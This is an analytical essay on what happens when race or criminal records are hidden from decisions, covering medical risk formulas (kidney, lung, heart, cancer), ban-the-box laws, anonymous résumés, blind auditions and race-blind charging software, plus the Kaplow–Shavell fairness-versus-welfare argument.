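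In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Like any blind score, it averages across groups, so it rates Black patients' kidneys as weaker than the old formula did and other patients' kidneys as slightly stronger. Some patients who aren't Black will therefore qualify a little later than before. Hospitals are still switching to the new formula, and McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

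Black patients who had already lost waiting time under the old formula needed a separate correction. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022 and began this correction in January 2023, as Poff (2025) describes in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. Every kidney transplant programme had a year to search its waiting list for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. According to guidance from the Organ Donation Alliance (2023), a programme must show that a candidate's eGFR was above 20 at some point but would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. The network then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time to an earlier date.

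Only candidates registered as Black can get this credit, so the network is using race to undo the effects of the earlier race-based formula. People who commented on the rules warned that programmes might overlook candidates of mixed background.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared kidney transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the correction, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026). By June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received waiting-time credit, with a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. Restoring lost waiting time once would produce that pattern.

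The type of transplant that increased also suggests that the policy caused the rise. HCPLive's *Rewriting race based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access* reports that Black candidates received more kidneys from deceased donors but not significantly more from living ones. Waiting time helps determine who gets a deceased donor's kidney, while living donors usually give to someone they know.

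The transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly, and a commentary published with the study took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. That conclusion is probably too strong, because moving some patients up the list does not increase the number of kidneys. Black patients make up about 30% of the list, so if the number of kidneys had been fixed, a rise of 5.3 per 1,000 for them would have meant a fall of about 2.3 per 1,000 for everyone else (5.3 × 0.3 / 0.7). A fall that small would be hard to detect, especially as the overall transplant rate was rising.

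Someone who judged the policy only by the total number of transplants would therefore see little reason for it. The better argument is that the old formula pushed Black patients back for no good medical reason, and the credit puts them where they should have been. A prioritarian could also support it because Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure, but less likely to get a transplant.

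The correction has missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, though some did not need it because doctors first discovered their kidney disease after their kidneys had failed. Others may have been listed at hospitals without the staff to search for old blood tests. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* followed 274 eligible patients at one centre. Only 109 received credit, averaging 2.7 years and reaching 21 years in one case. The centre lacked the laboratory records it needed for another 104, and nine patients had died.

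The study by Khazanchi and colleagues also does not show how much the policy improved anyone's health. Boston Medical Center, one of the hospitals involved, says in its announcement *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* that researchers still need to study longer-term outcomes.

### Lung function

A *spirometry* test measures how much air a person can breathe out and how quickly. Doctors compare the result with the value they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The old equations for calculating that value also included race, and gave lower values for Black patients.

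Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a White patient and 3.4 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and doctors treat anything below 80% of the expected volume as abnormal. With a race-neutral equation, the expected volume is 3.7 litres for both.

| Measured volume | White patient, old equation | Black patient, old equation | Either patient, new equation |
|---|---|---|---|
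| 2.9 litres | 73% (abnormal) | 85% (normal) | 78% (abnormal) |
| 3.1 litres | 78% (abnormal) | 91% (normal) | 84% (normal) |

With a volume of 2.9 litres, the Black patient gains a diagnosis. With 3.1 litres, the White patient loses one. Nobody's lungs have changed.

The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023. A year later, Diao and co-investigators estimated the effects of adopting them nationwide. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How switching to race neutral lung function equations would affect disease classification* (2024) gives their figures. "Nonobstructive impairment" in the table means the lungs hold or move less air than expected without signs of blocked airways.

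| Group | People with nonobstructive impairment | People whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.34 million more | 754,000 more |
| Hispanic | 1.37 million fewer | 181,000 fewer |
| White | 5.3 million fewer | 1.27 million fewer |

Veterans' disability payments depend partly on lung function tests. Under the new equations, which omit race, Black veterans would receive about $1.1 billion a year more in total, and White veterans $524 million less. Scientific American reports that the same study found the equations would also classify the lung disease of nearly half a million Black Americans as more severe.

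These are projections from survey data, and most people in the last column probably never wanted to be firefighters. But the projections show how the same change can help and harm members of one group. A Black veteran whose result moves from normal to abnormal could receive a disability payment but lose the chance to become a firefighter. Losing that chance might be good for him if his lungs are too weak for work in heavy smoke.

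So it matters which equation reflects people's health more accurately. Race-specific equations don't seem to predict illness better than neutral ones, though they should if Black people naturally had smaller lungs that worked just as well. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest CT Phenotypes* found that race-specific equations were no better at explaining breathlessness or damage visible on lung scans. Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well.

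*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites earlier evidence that people with the same low lung function face a similar risk of death whatever their race. If that is correct, the old equations classified some Black patients' poor lung function as normal when it was a warning sign.

Studies of patients show large changes in diagnosis. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that race-neutral equations raised the number of Black patients diagnosed with restricted lungs by nearly 40%. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation in a Safety-Net Cohort* found that, at a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, 34% of Black patients' lung-volume tests went from normal to abnormal, compared with 5% of White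 patients' tests. The hospital's laboratory replaced a much older set of equations, though, so removing race may not account for the whole change. These figures count only diagnoses, and a new diagnosis improves someone's life only if useful treatment or support follows.

### Heart disease

The old formula for heart disease risk could bring Black patients more treatment. Doctors used the 2013 "pooled cohort equations", which were separate for Black and White men and women, to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. If the risk was high enough, they recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that the formula estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them a disproportionate number of statins.

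The American Heart Association has since released the PREVENT equations, which leave race out. A formula that ignores race will recommend statins to fewer Black patients than one that raises their estimated risk. Whether this harms them depends on whether the extra risk was real. For example, if doctors recommend statins above a 7.5% risk, a Black patient whose estimate falls from 8% to 7% when race is removed will no longer be recommended one. If 8% was correct, she misses a drug that would have helped her slightly on balance, but if 7% was correct, she avoids a daily pill she didn't need.

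Comparing prescriptions before and after PREVENT would not show the effect of removing race, because the new equations also account for kidney and metabolic health. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to keep the old formula and change only its use of race.

### Cancer risk and missing family histories

A race term can also compensate for bad records. Many cancer formulas ask whether a patient's close relatives have had the disease. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality* that including race can help when those family histories are less reliable for Black patients than for White patients.

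Suppose one in five Black patients and one in five White patients have a close relative who had cancer. The patients with such a relative have a 6% risk of cancer themselves, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Doctors have recorded 90% of these family histories for White patients but only 50% for Black patients. Now consider the patients with no family history on file.

- Among White patients, about 2% have an unrecorded family history, so the group's average risk is 2.1%.
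- Among Black patients, 11% have one, so the average is 2.4%.

A model that uses race can learn this difference. A model without race gives all of these patients the same score, about 2.3% if the groups are the same size, which underestimates the Black patients' risk. The race term reflects how well doctors have recorded family histories, not biology, and it would become unnecessary if they took better histories.

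Here the recorded outcome is accurate, but one of the inputs is poor. The algorithm that predicted medical costs had the opposite problem. Its recorded outcome understated Black patients' needs, and a model that used race could have learned to understate them further.

### The welfare argument for using race

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) make a general case for race-aware medicine in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. They argue that including race can make predictions more accurate and that leaving it out could worsen health disparities.

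The reason is that extra information cannot make a well-informed doctor's decisions worse. Take patients who match on everything except race. Let w_g be the share who belong to group g, p_g that group's true risk, and c the threshold above which treatment is worthwhile. A doctor who knows patients' race can decide separately for each group, so the average benefit is

Σ w_g · max(p_g − c, 0).

A doctor who doesn't know it must make one decision for all of them, with an average benefit of

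max(Σ w_g · p_g − c, 0).

The first is never smaller than the second, because the doctor who knows patients' race can always ignore it. The two are equal when every group's risk is on the same side of the threshold.

For example, suppose half the patients have a risk of 9% and half have a risk of 7%, and treatment is worthwhile above 7.5%. A doctor who knows patients' race treats only the first half, for an average benefit of 0.0075. A doctor who doesn't know it treats everyone, for an average benefit of 0.005. Knowing race therefore raises the average benefit by 0.0025 per patient.

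This argument doesn't show that medical formulas should include race. It covers only the direct effects of treatment, not any loss of patients' trust or distortion of doctors' beliefs about race. It also depends on the risk estimates being correct, which critics of the kidney and lung formulas deny. And it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

### Large errors in risk, small losses for patients

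Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, measured the benefit of including race in risk estimates for three diseases. They took three formulas that doctors use and that include race, and made a race-blind version of each by averaging its predictions across racial groups. Then they compared which patients doctors would treat under each version.

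The first formula is the 2013 set of heart equations, with a threshold of 7.5% for statins. The second estimates a woman's five-year chance of breast cancer, and doctors may offer preventive drugs above 1.67%. The third estimates a smoker's five-year chance of lung cancer, with a threshold of 2% for a scan. For heart disease and breast cancer, the researchers applied the formulas to the same national health survey as in the diabetes example. For lung cancer, they used data from a trial with about 54,000 participants, about 90% of them White, and reweighted the data to match the American population.

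If the original formulas are accurate, the race-blind scores were often badly wrong. They underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer. They overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast cancer and lung cancer, and Hispanic patients' risk of lung cancer. White patients' scores changed little, because White patients are the largest group.

Yet using race made little difference to patients' welfare. In the table, one unit is the value of treating or screening someone who has or would develop the disease. The last column compares the blind formula with treating nobody.

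| Disease | Patients who get the same recommendation either way | Average gain from using race, per 10,000 people | Average gain from using the blind formula, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

For heart disease, the race-blind formula provides more than 99% of the benefit of the race-aware one. The groups whose race-blind scores were least accurate gained most from including race: Black patients for heart disease, Asian patients for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer. But no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases.

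One reason the gains are small is that, as with diabetes, a wrong score matters only if it moves a patient across the threshold, and few patients are close enough for that.

Second, the patients who do cross the threshold have little at stake, because at the threshold the expected benefit of treatment equals its cost and burden. By the p − c formula, a patient with an 8% risk who misses a statin loses 0.08 − 0.075, or 0.005 of the value of an appropriate treatment. A patient with a 7.6% risk loses 0.001.

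The table shows how close these patients were to the threshold. For heart disease, about 200 in every 10,000 people got a different recommendation, and together they gained 2.0 units, or 0.01 each. Their true risks were therefore only about one percentage point from the 7.5% threshold on average. The average distance was about a third of a percentage point for lung cancer and less than a fifth for breast cancer.

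The same team, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, had found this pattern for diabetes in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023). They calculated that if a test costs a patient $100 in money and time, using race is worth an average of $1.50 per person. It is worth nearly $8 for Asian patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients. Removing race changes the recommendation for about 16% of Asian patients, but most of them lose little as a result.

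This weakens the consequentialist case against blinding, because even a small side effect of using race could cancel the benefit. If seeing a field for race in the heart calculator made one patient in 190 ignore its advice, and those patients were typical, the loss would be about 2.0 units per 10,000 people (388 / 190), as much as the whole gain from using race. The 2025 study did not measure such reactions, and leaving race out might also discourage some patients from following the advice.

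On the other hand, a consequentialist should care about the total as well as the average. Among 50 million adults, a loss of 2.0 units per 10,000 people is worth as much as 10,000 appropriate treatments. Spreading that loss across many people makes it harder to notice but doesn't reduce the total. It should be compared with the total harm from using race, which would also be spread across millions of people.

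### When there isn't enough treatment for everyone

The reassuring result depends on setting the treatment threshold where treating and not treating are equally good for the patient. If treatment is scarce, the threshold has to be higher, and many people just below it would benefit a lot from treatment.

Coots and colleagues imagined a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, about the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Using race then added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to the roughly 533 from the race-blind formula. That added gain is nearly five times the largest for any group without a shortage. In the diabetes study, the researchers imagined a budget that covered screening for only half of Americans, and the gain for minority patients became about ten times larger.

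Suppose a Black patient has a 14% risk of heart disease and a White patient has a 10% risk, but a formula that ignores race gives both of them 12%. Statins are worthwhile above 7.5%. If there are enough for both patients, both get them whether or not the formula includes race. If there are only enough for one, the doctor can't tell from the race-blind formula which patient is at higher risk.

| | Expected benefit with a coin toss | Expected benefit when the doctor uses race |
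|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 0.0325 | 0.065 |
| White patient | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Total | 0.045 | 0.065 |

Using race raises the total by 0.02 because the treatment goes to the person who needs it more. The Black patient gains 0.0325, and the White patient loses 0.0125. The 80 units for Black patients similarly include treatment that other patients would have received under the race-blind formula, so the population as a whole gains less than that.

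A shortage of statins is hypothetical, but organs for transplant are always scarce, and some drugs were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many American states used race-aware formulas to decide who should get those drugs, on the principle that people at equal risk should get equal treatment.

Using race wrongly also does more harm when a treatment is scarce. The kidney adjustment affected a decision in which falling on the wrong side of a threshold could make a patient wait years longer. A mistaken race term in a formula for a cheap and plentiful drug would mostly have affected people with little to gain or lose.

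### What the estimates assume

In their study of three diseases, Coots and colleagues treat the race-aware formulas as correct, but they acknowledge that the formulas may contain systematic errors. They also warn of label bias, in which racial differences in recorded disease may partly reflect differences in diagnosis. In that case, some of the apparent gain from using race would be a loss.

The family histories in the breast cancer analysis illustrate how hard this is to rule out. The survey had not asked about relatives with breast cancer, so the researchers assigned a family history at random, using national figures of about 12% for White women and 9% for Black women. If doctors record family histories less fully for Black women, as Zink and co-authors suggest, part of that difference may not be real.

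The blind formulas were also simpler than the ones a hospital would build. A developer who removed race would normally fit a new formula and add other inputs that help to predict the disease, so blinding might do even less harm than the study suggests. But the extra inputs may not help much. In the diabetes study, the researchers added ten inputs to age and body mass index, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, and the blind scores were still wrong for the same groups.

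The researchers also assumed that finding or preventing a case does the same good for everyone. They found that accounting for age made little difference to their results, because both versions of each formula picked people of similar ages. Race might make more difference. Black women in the US get breast cancer less often than White women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. If preventing a case does more good for Black women, they should have a lower threshold, and a doctor who couldn't use race couldn't apply one. The researchers would then have underestimated how much blinding harms Black women.

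This also shows that a risk formula can do little about some disparities. A perfect estimate of who will get breast cancer would not explain why Black women with the disease are more likely to die, or improve their treatment.

### Why there is no single answer for medicine

The effect of removing race from even a single formula depends on how doctors use the result. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations urged doctors and pharmacists to use race-free kidney estimates in decisions about medication. When a patient's kidneys are weak, doctors often lower the dose of a drug or choose another one. Removing race will therefore reduce some Black patients' doses, as well as putting some on the transplant list sooner. Lower doses protect patients from side effects if the old formula overestimated their kidney function, but leave them undertreated if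 the new estimates are too low.

Whether removing race helps patients depends on whether the race term tracked a real difference in health. The evidence suggests that the lung adjustment did not, while the heart formula's may have. It also depends on what a higher or lower score leads to. The same Black patients who gain from a lower kidney estimate can lose from a lower heart estimate. Scarcity makes the effect larger, whether it is good or bad. When care is plentiful and doctors set the threshold where treatment becomes worthwhile, removing even an accurate race term harms the average patient very little. When patients are competing for organs or scarce drugs, a hospital needs much better evidence to justify either removing race or keeping it.

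## What happens when the people deciding cannot see race or a criminal record?

After an input is removed, a formula gives the same score to everyone whose remaining inputs match. People's decisions are harder to predict, because someone who cannot see a fact may try to guess it.

### Guessing from group membership

*Statistical discrimination* means guessing an unknown fact about a person from the group they belong to. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s. Unlike taste-based discrimination, it doesn't require the decision-maker to dislike the group. Agan and Starr (2016) explain in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* that the theory applies even when the decision-maker could find out the fact, as long as doing so would take time or money.

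Suppose an employer won't hire anyone with a felony conviction, and interviews applicants only if the chance that they have one is below 20%. It has 100 Black applicants, 25 of whom have a conviction, and 100 White applicants, 6 of whom do. These shares are close to national estimates that Agan and Starr cite. If the application form asks about convictions, the employer interviews the 75 Black and 94 White applicants without one. If the form doesn't ask but the employer can tell applicants' race, it interviews all 100 White applicants and no Black applicants. Hiding convictions then denies interviews to 75 Black applicants with clean records, and the 6 White applicants with convictions will probably be rejected later anyway.

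### Ban the box

Many American job applications have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws require employers to remove it. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the policy, though many cover only government jobs. Employers can still check records later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hope that employers will find it harder to reject someone they have met. Because Black men are more likely to have a record, many supporters also expected the laws to reduce racial gaps in employment.

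*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. The applicants had distinctively Black or White names, and some had a felony conviction. Employers that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison group, to account for other changes over the same period.

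Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before the laws banned the question, White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed it, White applicants got 43% more. The 2016 version of the study found some evidence that the gap widened both because Black applicants without convictions lost callbacks and because White applicants with convictions gained them.

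Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers exaggerate the racial difference in conviction rates. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an applicant's chance of a callback falls in proportion to how likely the employer thinks he is to have a conviction. If employers believed the national figures of 25% and 6%, removing the box would raise the White advantage from 7% to about 16%. To produce an advantage of 43%, employers would have to act as if about 65% of Black applicants and no White applicants had a conviction. Conviction rates are probably higher among young men seeking entry-level work than in the whole population, but not that unequal. However, an employer with a strict cut-off, like the one in the example, could produce a very large gap even with accurate beliefs.

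### Did fewer Black men get jobs?

Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so the experiment does not show who was hired. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied actual employment from 2004 to 2014 using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a law with changes in places that had not yet adopted one. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The estimated reduction for similar Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but the evidence for it was weaker.

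Other results also suggest statistical discrimination. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, were more likely to have a job after the laws took effect. That would be surprising if employers simply disliked Black workers. The harm to young Black men was greater when national unemployment was high and employers could be choosier.

Studies of drug tests and credit checks point to similar conclusions. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak, which found that Black employment rose by 7–30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. The likely reason is that a test let men who did not use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race. Econofact, a website that summarises economic research, reports that bans on checking applicants' credit histories reduced the rate at which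 Black jobseekers found work by 7–16%.

The evidence is mixed, partly because young Black men with and without records have opposing interests. Agan and Starr describe a study by Finlay of states that put criminal records online. Black men without records did better when employers could check for records, but young Black men as a whole seemed to do worse. A prioritarian might favour hiding records even if slightly fewer Black men had jobs overall, because people leaving prison have some of the worst prospects.

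Later researchers have questioned whether total employment fell. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected mistakes in Doleac and Hansen's list of laws. The corrections hardly changed the results from the Current Population Survey. But with the corrected list, they found no statistically significant effect in the American Community Survey, which should be better at detecting one because it covers many more people.

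Doleac and Hansen had already given a reason to distrust the larger survey, which changed its employment questions in 2008. That change is a problem only when comparing years before it with years after it. When they used the larger survey from 2008 onwards, they found a fall in Black men's employment, but they relied on the uncorrected list of laws.

Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. For young Black men without degrees, they found a fall of three to four points between 2004 and 2014, a rise of two points between 2014 and 2019, and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those jobs are too few to explain so large a fall, so Kaestner and Wang suspect it was a coincidence. They also found no sign that the laws helped. One reason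 may be weak enforcement, since 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016.

The experiment and the later employment studies are compatible. Agan and Starr measured callbacks at companies that removed the box, but total employment might hardly change if many other employers ignored the law, or if the men these companies turned away found work elsewhere. The evidence that hiding records can increase racial discrimination is therefore stronger than the evidence that these laws have put many Black men out of work.

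Supporters of the laws object to how critics use these findings. The National Employment Law Project, in *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, complains that the critics' argument "blames the reform" instead of the root of the problem, and the law professor Noah Zatz also thinks the blame is misplaced in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*. They are right that an employer who rejects a man because of his race is responsible for doing so, and American law forbids it. But legislators still have to predict how employers will respond to a new law. If they expect more discrimination, they could pass the law and fund enforcement against discrimination, or decide not to pass it.

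### Anonymous résumés in France

Anonymous résumés hide clues to a person's race but not their criminal record, the reverse of ban the box. In 2006, France passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to use them, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce the law. The state employment agency tried a voluntary version in 2009, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated with a randomised experiment in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015).

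J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France* reports that 62% of the firms the agency invited agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agency employee chose candidates with suitable skills. The firm then received, at random, either their ordinary résumés or versions without the name, address, sex, age, nationality, photograph and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates and counted anyone who was an immigrant, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood as a minority candidate.

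The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points below when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so the interviews that minority candidates lost went to other candidates. The Connexion's news report *Anonymous CVs don't work* puts a minority candidate's chance of an interview at one in 10 with an ordinary résumé and one in 22 with an anonymous one. It adds that anonymity reduced another bias, in which men tend to recruit men and women tend to recruit women.

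The result is probably due in large part to which firms took part. Firms that volunteered were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that declined. Anonymity stopped them from favouring these candidates and also removed context for other facts on the resume. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that gaps in employment were more common among minority candidates, and that sympathetic firms may have overlooked such gaps when they knew who the candidate was. A recruiter who can see a candidate's address might attribute a year without work to discrimination or a poor local job market, while one who can't might attribute it to laziness.

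A compulsory rule would also cover firms that use names to reject people. Suppose favourable firms interview 10% of minority candidates when they see names, prejudiced firms interview 1%, and both interview 5% when they don't. Anonymity then lowers the interview rate for minority candidates by 5 percentage points at favourable firms and raises it by 4 at prejudiced ones. It would help them overall only if prejudiced firms received more than five-ninths of minority candidates' applications. The experiment could not measure what the firms that declined to take part would have done, so it is strong evidence against the voluntary scheme but much weaker evidence against a compulsory one. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015.

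### Blind auditions

The most famous success of blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began to hold auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied their audition records and estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by half, and her chance of winning the final round by much more.

The study's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2019, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out that many of its estimates have very wide margins of error. In semi-final rounds, the screen seemed to hurt women. Simple comparisons also showed women doing worse in blind rounds than in open ones, and the benefit appeared only when Goldin and Rouse compared the same musicians under both conditions. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged the wide margins of error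 and the semi-final result, and suggested that blind auditions might have attracted weaker female candidates. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on the relatively few musicians who auditioned both ways.

In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) tested how blinding affects who applies, using an online experiment in which some participants acted as recruiters for a coding task and others as candidates. Recruiters who could see candidates' sex were less likely to hire women than men with the same qualifications. Women were more willing to apply when the process was blind, while men were equally willing either way. The candidates who did best on the coding test had the strongest preference for blind applications, so the extra applicants were not especially weak.

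Blinding also made rejection more discouraging for women and older people. The researchers told every candidate that a recruiter would have rejected them, and then offered another chance to apply. A woman who knows that the recruiter saw her sex can blame prejudice for the rejection, but after a blind rejection she is more likely to blame her own ability. Overall, the people hired under blinding were still at least as skilled as those hired without it, and no less likely to be women or older. However, the participants were playing for small payments, and they might persist for longer in a real career.

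### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors read police reports when they decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Clues to a person's race can appear anywhere in the text, so hiding race is harder than putting a musician behind a screen. Software can now remove these clues before prosecutors read the report.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) describes an early system that a large American district attorney's office used on felony cases. Readers found it hard to guess a suspect's race from the edited reports. Charging rates barely changed, but the researchers had found little evidence that the office treated suspects differently by race even before it used the software, so there may have been little bias for blinding to remove.

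In 2022, California passed a law requiring all its prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a tool they built for this purpose. It extracts the text of a report, finds the narrative and uses a language model to replace racial clues with neutral labels. It also removes some clues the law does not cover, such as addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles. Half of California's 58 counties reported using bc2, and prosecutors reviewed at least 119,030 cases with it in 2025.

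Walia and colleagues first checked whether the tool removed what it should. They tested it on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions and counted a report as a failure if it still contained even one clue that the law requires prosecutors' offices to hide. Only 3.3% failed. Testing had shown that an earlier version sometimes left in abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

They then asked how well someone could guess a person's race from the clues that would remain if the editing worked perfectly. A language model rated the clues in 1,445 reports, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was White. The table gives the AUC within each county. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

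| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report edited as the law requires | 0.702 |
| Report edited by bc2 | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

Prosecutors will always know the basic facts, so editing could not bring the figure much below 0.529. The legally required changes remove only about 41% of the difference between the full report's figure and 0.529. The extra changes in bc2 remove 43% of the remaining difference. Walia and colleagues therefore recommend that California also require offices to hide locations and more physical details.

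Removing every clue would create problems. For example, a victim's exact words may reveal a dialect, but a prosecutor may need them to understand what happened. The figures also describe a computer's guesses, and experienced prosecutors might guess better or worse.

Walia and colleagues warn that blinding could fail even if the editing were perfect. Where most arrested people belong to a disadvantaged group, readers may assume that every suspect does. Suppose most people arrested in a county are Black, and a prosecutor there charges 60% of Black people and 50% of White people in otherwise identical cases. If she pictures a Black suspect whenever she reads an edited report, she will charge 60% of both groups. The racial gap disappears, but some White suspects are worse off and no Black suspect is better off. An auditor who compared only the two groups' charging rates would record this levelling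 down as a success.

Nobody yet knows whether prosecutors react this way. Walia and colleagues recently finished a randomised trial of how race-blind charging affects prosecutors' decisions. The trial should provide better evidence than tests of the software.

### When does hiding a fact help?

Hiding a fact is most likely to help when the fact provokes prejudice, carries little useful information and is hard to guess. Orchestra auditions come closest to meeting all three conditions. Many people in the music world once openly doubted that women could play as well as men. Once judges have heard a musician play, they learn nothing useful from knowing her sex, and some orchestras put down carpet so that judges couldn't guess it from the sound of her shoes.

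Each of the other cases falls short in some way. Employers may overestimate the danger of hiring someone with a conviction, but they care enough about convictions to guess who has one, and race is an easy basis for guessing. The French volunteers already showed little prejudice against minority candidates, and they used names and addresses partly to interpret the rest of the résumé fairly. In charging decisions, race should have no bearing on whether the evidence is strong enough, so hiding it loses little. The benefit depends on how biased the office is and how much its prosecutors can still infer about race.

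An organisation can check these conditions before it adopts blinding. It could send its own recruiters matched résumés with different names to see whether they discriminate, and in which direction. It could also ask the recruiters to guess the hidden fact from the edited documents. If they guess confidently and wrongly, hiding the fact may do more harm than showing it.

Hiding race as well sometimes solves the problem created by hiding criminal records. If the employer in the opening example could see neither, it would estimate every applicant's chance of having a conviction at 15.5%, below its 20% limit, and would interview all 200. But if 80% of the applicants were Black, the average would be 21.2%, and the employer would not think anyone worth interviewing. It would have a strong reason to look for other clues, such as addresses or gaps in employment, or to recruit somewhere else.

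## Does a fair procedure matter even when it makes nobody better off?

Some defenders of fairness think a decision-maker should sometimes follow a fair procedure even if people would be better off without it. Critics reply that this can hurt the people the procedure is meant to respect.

### An argument that fairness can hurt everyone

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) give the best-known version of this objection in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They argue that any principle that gives weight to something besides welfare will sometimes favour a policy that leaves everyone worse off. Applied to a clinic choosing between a race-blind and a race-aware model, the argument has four steps.

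1. Suppose that every patient would be exactly as well off under either model. Someone who gives blinding weight of its own must rank the blind model higher, because otherwise welfare alone would decide.
2. Now suppose that the race-aware model costs slightly less to run, and every patient gets a share of the saving. If the saving is small enough, the blind model still ranks higher.
3. Every patient is now better off under the race-aware model, but the principle favours the blind one.
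4. According to the Pareto principle, a policy that is better for everyone is better. Anyone who accepts this must therefore reject the principle that gave blinding its own weight.

For example, suppose an official scores each model by adding up the welfare of 1,000 patients, plus a bonus of 5 points if the model ignores race. If the race-aware model makes each patient better off by 0.001 points, it gains 1 point in total but still scores 4 points lower than the race-blind model.

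The second step assumes *continuity*, which means that a tiny change in how much everyone has of some good, such as money, cannot reverse a ranking that was not a tie. The formal result covers any function that assigns a number to each complete description of the world. If the function is continuous in at least one such good and depends on anything besides people's welfare, it must sometimes rank a state above one that everybody strictly prefers.

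Kaplow and Shavell direct the argument at ideas such as reward for merit and punishment that fits the crime. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2003), they exempt many purely distributive principles. The argument doesn't apply to giving priority to the worse-off, because that depends only on how well off people are. But a function that depends only on welfare can still violate the Pareto principle. The city that subtracted a large penalty for inequality considered only welfare, yet it preferred a policy that was worse for both groups.

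Diabetes screening comes close to a real example. If the risk estimates are right, and we count only the effects of screening, no patient can expect to gain from blinding, and some Asian and White patients can expect to lose. But blinding does help the few White patients with diabetes whom only the blind model would send for a test.

### Must fairness conflict with the Pareto principle?

The legal philosopher Jules Coleman thinks that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. In *The Grounds of Welfare*, a review of Kaplow and Shavell's book, Coleman (2003) points out that they define fairness as whatever matters apart from welfare. It follows trivially that pursuing fairness can reduce welfare and that pursuing welfare can reduce fairness, but neither fact shows which should take priority.

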